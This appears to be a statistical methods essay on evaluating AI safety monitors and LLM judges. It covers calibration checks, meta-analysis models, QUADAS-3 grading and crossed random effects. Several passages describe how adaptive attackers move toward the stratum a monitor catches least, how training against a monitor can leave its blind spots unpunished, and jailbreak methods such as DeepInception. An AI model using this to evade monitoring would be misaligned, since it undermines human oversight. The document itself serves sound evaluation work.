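When fresh labels are too expensive for a full estimate, a smaller labelled sample can still test whether old error rates apply. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 outputs from each new system and checking whether the calibrated scores are right on average. They calibrated a cheap judge on one chatbot and tested it on four variants. Three passed, but the fourth, which they had instructed to give unhelpful answers, failed clearly because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment shows that the test can detect disagreement with a stronger model, but not whether it can detect disagreement with people.

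A sample of that size is too small for rare harms. At a harm rate of 2%, 200 random labels give a standard error of about 0.8 points for the monitor in the example. The test would reliably detect only errors of about 2.3 points or more, which is larger than the harm rate. Checking the two error rates separately is more informative. About 100 harmful items from the old traffic and 100 from the new would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 88.5% to 73%.

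An average can also look right because errors cancel. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which moved the measured rate by only 4 points. The same judge would distort the rate much more on data with a different share of positive items.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that the error rates are equal. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with its interval. On mathematics questions, that interval included zero for Mistral Large, but the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level. A stricter approach is to decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable and reuse the calibration only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

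Some teams instead periodically rescore a fixed set of labelled outputs. Li points out that this detects changes in the judge but not in what the new agent produces, because the outputs stay the same. Difficulty matters as well as the source of the outputs. *SCOPE* (2026) set a judge's confidence threshold so that at most 10% of its accepted verdicts would be wrong. A threshold set on an easier benchmark and applied to a harder one resulted in up to 20% being wrong.

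### Attackers who respond to the monitor

Reweighting assumes that the monitor doesn't affect the mix of traffic it faces. That is reasonable for people who make harmful requests by accident, but it fails for attackers who notice what gets blocked and try something else.

Suppose 1,000 attackers start with the test set's mix of 70% in A, 20% in B and 10% in C. The monitor blocks 885 of them. If all 885 switch to C and try again, it blocks only 531. Its sensitivity has dropped from 88.5% to 60% with no change to the monitor, and 469 attackers have succeeded. If each attempt in C has an independent 40% chance of getting through, a third attempt by those still blocked would bring the total to about 681.

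Real attackers look for weak points. Timm and colleagues found roughly ten times as many widely effective jailbreaks when experts chose the combinations of techniques as when a program chose them at random. But attackers may not all end up in the weakest stratum. An attack in C may take more skill or get worse answers from the model, and many people will give up after one refusal.

Training can have a similar effect without any attacker. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor flags its misbehavior, the kinds of misbehavior the monitor misses go unpunished and may become the most common. In either case the monitor's flag rate would fall, which could mean that there is less harm or that the monitor is missing more of it.

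An evaluator who expects the mix of harmful attempts to shift in response to the monitor should report the range of possible sensitivities, here 60% to 95%, and the worst stratum's figure beside the average. Partial knowledge of the mix can narrow the range. If at least a fifth of harmful attempts will always be the plain kind in A, sensitivity can't fall below 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

The lower end of the range is an estimate. Twelve catches out of 20 in stratum C give a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. With many small strata, the one with the lowest measured sensitivity may be lowest by chance, so a fresh sample from it is worth labeling. There may also be a worse stratum that nobody has tested.

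### Which figure to use

The reweighted average suits decisions about total volume when the traffic mix is fairly stable. An operator can use it to predict how much accidental misuse the monitor will miss, or to choose between two monitors for ordinary traffic. Correcting a measured harm rate requires the error rates for the traffic that produced the measurement, even if the operator expects that traffic to change.

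The worst stratum matters more when a single success could do great damage and attackers can try repeatedly. A company deciding whether a monitor is enough to prevent help with biological weapons should not be reassured by a sensitivity of 88.5% or even 73%. A persistent attacker would face a sensitivity closer to 60% on each attempt, and the monitor's chance of stopping every one of several attempts is lower still.

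Each stratum's share of the misses shows where improvement would help most. In the expected mix, the monitor misses 27% of all cases, with 1 percentage point coming from A, 6 from B and 20 from C, so work on C would bring the largest gain. If attackers adapt, however, raising sensitivity in C from 60% to 90% would improve the worst case only to 80%, because B would then be the weakest stratum.

When some cases do much more harm than others, evaluators can weight cases by harm as well as by number. In the test set's mix, the monitor misses 11.5% of cases. If each case in C does ten times as much harm as one in A or B, the missed cases account for 25% of the harm.

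## Combining results from many datasets and studies

Reweighting requires the monitor's sensitivity in each stratum and an estimate of the traffic mix. Someone choosing a monitor often has neither, only results from several datasets that differ in attacks, labels and thresholds. Meta-analysis statistically combines such results into an average and estimates how much they vary between datasets. This variation matters more than the average to someone about to use the monitor on new traffic.

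A search found no published meta-analysis of guardrails or safety judges. The closest work, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), collects 13 studies that compared language-model judges with human experts on healthcare tasks. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement would be a poor measure to combine across studies of safety monitors, because it depends on how common harmful outputs are. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything agrees with the labellers on 98% of them.

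### Why a plain average misleads

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, worked with NVIDIA to compare guardrails on three open datasets, and used average F1 as the main result. Because F1 depends on the share of harmful items in a dataset, the average partly reflects the share each dataset's makers chose. Averaging sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this but ignores the trade-off between them.

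In an invented example, a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and cases score two points higher than non-cases on average. Two studies test it at different thresholds.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Study with a low threshold | 98% | 50% |
| Study with a high threshold | 50% | 98% |
| Plain average | 74% | 74% |
| Real performance at the halfway threshold | 84% | 84% |

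When this monitor's sensitivity is 74%, its specificity is 91%, so no threshold gives 74% for both. The plain average makes the monitor look worse than it is only because the two studies set their thresholds differently.

Derezea, Ades and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Support Document 25*, a guide for the body that assesses treatments and tests for England's health service, list three things a combined analysis has to allow for. First, studies usually differ by more than chance would explain. Second, sensitivity tends to be lower where specificity is higher. Third, many studies have very few or no errors of one kind, which breaks methods that rely on normal approximations.

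### The bivariate model

The standard method is the bivariate random-effects model, which has two levels. Within study i, the counts are binomial:

caught cases ~ Binomial(number of cases, sensitivityᵢ)

cleared non-cases ~ Binomial(number of non-cases, specificityᵢ)

Across studies, the logits (log-odds) of sensitivity and specificity follow a joint normal distribution with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a correlation. The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas sensitivity and specificity must lie between 0% and 100%.

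The binomial level gives large studies more influence and can handle perfect scores. A result of 20 out of 20 has no finite logit, but the model uses only the probability of that result at each possible sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 95%, for example, the probability is 36%. The correlation accounts for the trade-off between the two measures. In the two-study example, averaging on the logit scale gives 87% for both measures, much closer to the real 84% than the plain average was.

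Converting m₁ and m₂ back to percentages gives the summary point, which is the sensitivity and specificity of a typical study (the medians across studies, not the means). Analysts then draw two regions around this point on a graph of sensitivity against the false positive rate. The confidence region shows where the true summary point is likely to be, and it shrinks towards a single point as more studies are added. The prediction region shows where the true sensitivity and specificity of a new, similar study are likely to be, so it never shrinks below the spread caused by real variation between studies.

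Derezea and colleagues apply the model to 19 studies of B type natriuretic peptide, the blood marker for heart failure. The summary sensitivity is 95% (95% interval 93 to 97) and the summary specificity is 63% (50 to 75). The standard deviation of logit specificity is 1.09, so specificity in 95% of such studies would lie between about 17% and 94%. A hospital that expected its own specificity to fall between 50% and 75% could therefore be badly wrong. All 19 studies used roughly the same cut-off, so different thresholds can't explain the variation in specificity.

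### Six datasets by hand

Suppose a monitor has been tested on six datasets, each large enough for sampling error to be ignored.

| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Logit | 3.48 | 2.75 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The logits have a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 1.15. A logit of 1.90 is a sensitivity of 87%. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

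1.90 ± 2.57 × 1.15/√6, or 0.69 to 3.11,

which is 67% to 96%. The 95% prediction interval for a new dataset is

1.90 ± 2.78 × 1.15 × √(1 + 1/6), or −1.56 to 5.36,

which is about 17% to 99.5%. The multipliers come from the t distribution with five and four degrees of freedom. Using four for the prediction interval is a common convention in meta-analysis; five would give 21% to 99.4%.

The confidence interval estimates the monitor's average sensitivity over all datasets of this kind, but the deployer's traffic is one new dataset. With 600 datasets and the same spread, the confidence interval would narrow to about 86% to 88%, while the prediction interval would still run from 41% to 98.5%. The same calculation also gives a chance of about 35% that the monitor's sensitivity on the next dataset is below 80%.

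This prediction is unreliable because its width depends on a standard deviation estimated from only six datasets. The 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.72 to 2.83. If the median is 87%, the lower value would put 95% of datasets between 62% and 96%, and the upper value would put them between 3% and almost 100%. Six results are also too few to show whether the logits are normally distributed, and the prediction's lower limit depends heavily on that assumption.

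A full model has to estimate five quantities (two means, two standard deviations and the correlation), so Derezea and colleagues suggest simplifying it or adding outside knowledge as a Bayesian prior when there are few studies. They show that if the median sensitivity is 90%, a standard deviation of 0.5 puts 95% of studies between 77% and 96%, and a standard deviation of 2 puts them between 15% and 100%. An analyst who finds the second range absurd can give large standard deviations a low prior probability. That range may be realistic for monitors, though, since some detectors catch nearly every attack of one type and hardly any of another.

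The prediction also assumes that the new traffic resembles a random draw from the population that produced the six datasets. Public benchmarks are not a random sample of deployments, so the interval could be too narrow even if it is estimated well.

If each dataset had only 100 cases, sampling error would account for about a tenth of the variance between the six logits. The binomial level of the full model would separate sampling error from the real variation.

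### A summary curve instead of a point

A single summary point makes most sense when every study used the same threshold. Many judges have no explicit threshold, because they are language models told to answer yes or no, and a change in the instructions can make them flag more readily. The summary ROC model of Rutter and Gatsonis suits this situation. It gives each study its own ROC curve, the curve that a monitor follows as its threshold moves:

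logit(sensitivityᵢ) = √λ × (θᵢ + αᵢ/2)

logit(false positive rateᵢ) = (θᵢ − αᵢ/2) / √λ

Here θᵢ is how readily the monitor flags in study i, and αᵢ is how well it separates cases from non-cases. Both vary between studies, but all studies share the shape λ, because one point per study is not enough to estimate a separate shape for each.

Without study-level explanatory variables, this is the bivariate model written in another way, with λ = σ₁/σ₂. The summary curve is then

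logit(sensitivity) = m₁ + (σ₁/σ₂) × (m₂ − logit(specificity)),

a straight line through the summary point on the logit scale.

Derezea and colleagues fit the model to 45 studies of X-rays for early tooth decay, where dentists judge the images by eye. The summary point is a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of about 90%. On the curve, sensitivity is about 36% at a false positive rate of 5% and about 64% at a rate of 20%. If the dentists had differed only in how readily they diagnosed decay, the correlation between logit sensitivity and logit specificity would have been −1. The estimate was −0.52, so the X-rays also separated decayed from healthy teeth better in some studies than in others.

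The curve does not show which threshold produces each point. When studies report results at several numerical thresholds, a larger statistical model can include those values and estimate sensitivity and specificity at each. Developers of monitors that output scores could make this possible by publishing results at three or four thresholds instead of one.

### Explaining the differences with meta-regression

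Meta-regression tests whether some feature of the studies explains why their results differ. For sensitivity, the simplest version is

logit(sensitivityᵢ) = a + b × featureᵢ + remaining variation

where the feature might be 1 for datasets of role-play attacks and 0 for others. The bivariate model can include a similar term for specificity. If the feature matters, the remaining variation is smaller and the prediction for a new dataset with a known value of the feature is more precise.

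The main hazard is that datasets differ in many ways at once. In *RH-Detect*, all the deception items came from one dataset, so a meta-regression on deception would in effect compare that dataset with the rest. A feature that varies within datasets gives better evidence, because the labellers, the threshold and the watched model are the same on both sides of each comparison. For example, if each of ten datasets reports sensitivity separately for stories and lists, the analyst can compare the two within each dataset and combine the ten differences.

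Prevalence is a convenient explanatory variable because nearly every study reports it. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, recommend checking whether accuracy varies with it, since differences in prevalence can indicate that studies differ in their populations or design. Derezea and colleagues point to readers' expectations as another possible cause of such a link, besides the severity effect described earlier. If readers who expect more disease diagnose it more readily, sensitivity rises with prevalence and specificity falls. The makers of safety benchmarks, however, usually choose the share of harmful items, so a link with prevalence is more likely to come from how they built the dataset than from how severe the harm is.

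When there are few studies, a feature can easily seem to explain differences in sensitivity by chance. Suppose datasets 1 to 3 in the worked example contain plain requests and datasets 4 to 6 contain disguised ones. The typical sensitivity is 94% for the first group and 73% for the second, the grouping removes two thirds of the variance, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.03. But there are only ten ways to divide six datasets into two groups of three. An analyst who tries five irrelevant features, each dividing the datasets in one of these ways at random, has a 41% chance of finding at least one that groups the three lowest sensitivities together. A permutation test is more cautious and could never give a p-value below 0.10 here.

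Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis*, examined how 100 medical meta-analyses from 2024 handled differences between studies. Sixty-one looked for explanations of the differences. Those 61 meta-analyses typically included 12 studies and tested four features, which left about six studies in each subgroup.

Of the 37 analyses that formally tested for differences, 25 found at least one significant result. Those 25 tested a median of five features, while the other 12 tested a median of 1.5, although both groups included similar numbers of studies. Mischinger and colleagues suspect that many of the significant results come from repeated testing. Testing five features for both sensitivity and specificity takes ten tests, which would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time if the tests were independent.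 The observed share was higher, at 68%, so some of the reported differences are probably real, but the p-values don't show which.

Researchers tested fewer features when they planned their investigations in advance. Protocols were available for 43 of the 61 meta-analyses, and 19 of these had planned all their investigations. Those 19 tested a median of one feature, compared with five for the meta-analyses whose investigations were all unplanned.

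The *Cochrane Handbook*, the main manual for medical reviews, advises having at least ten studies for each feature. Mischinger and colleagues conclude that the typical meta-analysis meets this standard, because the typical subgroup had six studies and splitting ten studies into two subgroups would leave five in each. They consider each feature separately, whereas an earlier review divided the number of studies by the number of features. By that measure, a meta-analysis with 12 studies and four features has only three studies per feature.

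The meta-analyses also often used a poor statistical model. Of the 44 that described their model clearly, 14 analysed sensitivity and specificity separately, which ignores the trade-off between them.

### Unpublished results and small studies

A meta-analysis can include only the results that researchers can find. Suppose a monitor's true sensitivity is 80% everywhere, and developers publish a test only if the result is at least 85%. About 41% of tests with 20 cases would reach 85%, and those tests would average 88%. Only about 4% of tests with 200 cases would reach 85%. A meta-analysis of the published tests would overestimate sensitivity, and most of its evidence would come from small tests.

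Analysts look for this by checking whether small studies report better results than large ones. The usual method, the Deeks test, compares the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio with study size. It measures size by

effective sample size = 4 × cases × non-cases / (cases + non-cases).

A benchmark with 50 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones has an effective size of only 198, because the small number of harmful prompts limits the precision of its results.

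Nonomiya and Nishida (2026), in *Small-study effects on the hierarchical summary ROC curve*, show that the Deeks test can confuse accuracy with threshold. The log diagnostic odds ratio is logit sensitivity plus logit specificity. In the Rutter and Gatsonis model, the quantity that depends only on accuracy is

logit(sensitivity) + λ × logit(specificity).

The two are the same only if λ is 1, which makes the summary curve symmetric. If λ isn't 1 and small studies use lower thresholds than large ones, the odds ratio can change with study size even though accuracy doesn't.

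In simulations with 30 studies where only the threshold changed with study size, the Deeks test was significant at the 10% level up to 36% of the time on the most asymmetric curves. Nonomiya and Nishida's test, which uses the accuracy quantity, was significant 10% to 13% of the time.

They also reanalysed a review of stool tests for bowel cancer in which λ was 2.11. In the smaller studies, the tests flagged samples more readily and were less accurate. On the odds-ratio scale, the difference in flagging cancelled about three quarters of the difference in accuracy, and the Deeks test found no significant difference between small and large studies (p = 0.41). Their own test found lower accuracy in the small studies (p = 0.03). They had searched for a review with an asymmetric curve, so this example shows that the problem can occur but doesn't show how often.

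Neither test can identify why results vary with study size. Selective publication, poorer methods and real differences between populations are all possible causes. In the stool-test review, the small studies had worse results, which is the opposite of what publishing only the small studies with good results would produce. For monitors, small test sets often contain new attacks written by hand, while large ones are often generated automatically, so differences between the attacks could easily explain a link between results and size.

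### Grading the evidence with QUADAS-3

Pooling many flawed studies gives a precise but wrong answer, so medical reviewers grade each result first. The usual tool is QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). The current version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol. Reviewers use it to judge two problems. Risk of bias is the risk that a result is wrong for the study's own question. An applicability concern means that the study's question differs from the reviewer's. For example, the Portuguese sensitivity for *Helicobacter pylori* was valid in Portugal but would raise a serious applicability concern in a review about Mozambique.

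Reviewers begin by stating their question and describing an ideal study that would answer it. For a monitor, the ideal study might run a fixed version at a fixed threshold on a random sample of a month's traffic, and have experts label every item without seeing the monitor's verdicts. They then compare real results with this ideal in four domains, and judge applicability in the first three, as the University of Bristol explains. The questions below are one way to adapt the domains to monitors.

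| Domain | Risk of bias | Applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Did the evaluators sample items fairly, or collect obvious examples? | Do the attacks, languages and watched models match the intended use? |
| Index test | Did they fix the threshold and instructions before seeing the results? | Is it the same version, reading the same input? |
| Target condition | Did labellers work without seeing the monitor's verdict? | Does "harmful" mean what the deployer means by it? |
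| Analysis | Did they count unreadable verdicts and disputed items? | |

*Quadas-3* (2026) replaces the "Flow and Timing" domain with one called "Analysis". It also has reviewers grade each estimate separately instead of the whole study. This suits monitor studies well, because one paper may report both a careful result on human-labelled replies and a weak one on replies labelled by another model.

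The grades can be severe. An early application, *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, reviews a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancers. It rates 20 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias for how researchers chose participants, and 13 for how they ran or interpreted the stain. The reasons include hand-picked patients, thresholds set after the results were known and the removal of unclear results, faults also found in many evaluations of monitors.

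Comparing two monitors requires additional checks, such as whether both were tested on the same items. A separate tool, QUADAS-C, covers these. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, which adapts such tools to AI, notes that current guidance recommends using QUADAS-C alongside QUADAS-3.

### When studies share datasets and judges

Medical meta-analyses usually assume that each study has its own patients. Studies of monitors share data much more often, because researchers test many monitors on a few public datasets. For example, the restyling experiment and the experiment with added passages both used replies from JailbreakBench. If those replies are unusually easy to flag, every sensitivity estimate based on them will be too high.

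Crossed random effects allow for this by giving each monitor and each dataset its own effect:

logit(sensitivity) = mean + monitor effect + dataset effect + effect of that pairing

Suppose these three effects have standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and researchers test ten monitors on the same six datasets. Treating the 60 results as independent would give the mean a standard error of 0.16. The correct figure is 0.44, because there are only six datasets. Testing 100 monitors would reduce it only to 0.41.

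If all the monitors are tested on the same items, the statistical model can also include an effect for each item. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) does this for search models, with an effect for each query nested within its dataset. A query that is hard for every search model then counts as one hard query, not as separate evidence from each search model.

The pairing effect matters because a dataset isn't equally hard for every monitor. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 general-purpose judges on three benchmarks, and ten of them moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one and 19th on another. Some of these changes in rank exaggerate the differences in performance, because the judges' scores on the first benchmark were so close together that small differences could change the order.

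With many monitors, datasets and languages, there are too many pairings to estimate each one separately. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. It treats the pairings as random effects, which is partial pooling applied across studies.

When a judge decides the outcome, the analysis should also include an effect for the judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separated the variation in chatbot scores into parts due to the scenario, the generated reply and the judge. At the default setting, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score. Adding scenarios can't average out a judge's general leniency. The judge effect should account for the judge's instructions as well as its model, because *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that even methods using the same underlying model differed substantially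 in how well they agreed with human labels.

Including one effect per judge in the statistical model may still not make attack success rates comparable. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on 50 requests and three models, for 150 attempts per attack. A trained classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, while a language model with written scoring rules counted 56. For translation into rare languages, the classifier counted 94 successes and the language model counted 4. Neither judge is stricter on every attack, so the statistical model needs a separate effect for each pairing of judge and attack, or human labels to correct the judge for each attack.

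The number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one model, an attack that rewrites requests led DeepInception by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five replies per request and the rewriting attack to a single search.

### Missing counts and short-lived models

The bivariate model needs four counts from each dataset: cases caught and missed, and non-cases flagged and cleared. Many papers on monitors publish only F1. On a dataset with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, an F1 of 0.80 could come from any of these results:

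| Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.80 |

If the paper also gives accuracy and the numbers of harmful and harmless items, the analyst can solve for the counts. When group sizes are missing, intervals can help, because a given sensitivity and exact interval fit only certain numbers of cases. Nonomiya and Nishida reconstructed the counts for 42 groups of patients this way. They repeated the analysis with the smallest and largest counts they considered, because some groups had more than one possible answer, and reached the same conclusions. Analysts should ask the authors for the counts before attempting this.

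Developers also replace monitors within months. A single estimate pooled across every version of LlamaGuard would not describe any of them, since the later versions behave very differently from the first. An analyst can give each version its own effect in the statistical model, or include only the current version and have fewer results. The model's estimates for datasets may stay useful longer. If a dataset of encoded attacks has been hard for every monitor so far, it will probably be hard for the next one too, unless the developers trained that monitor on it.

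The prediction interval should also be wider for a new monitor than for one with many published results. With the standard deviations in the crossed example, variation from the dataset and the pairing gives a well-tested monitor's logit sensitivity on a new dataset a standard deviation of about 1.12. For an untested monitor, the standard deviation rises to about 1.22 because the monitor's effect is also unknown. The increase is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the dataset, so testing the new monitor on the deployer's traffic would help much more than testing it on further benchmarks.
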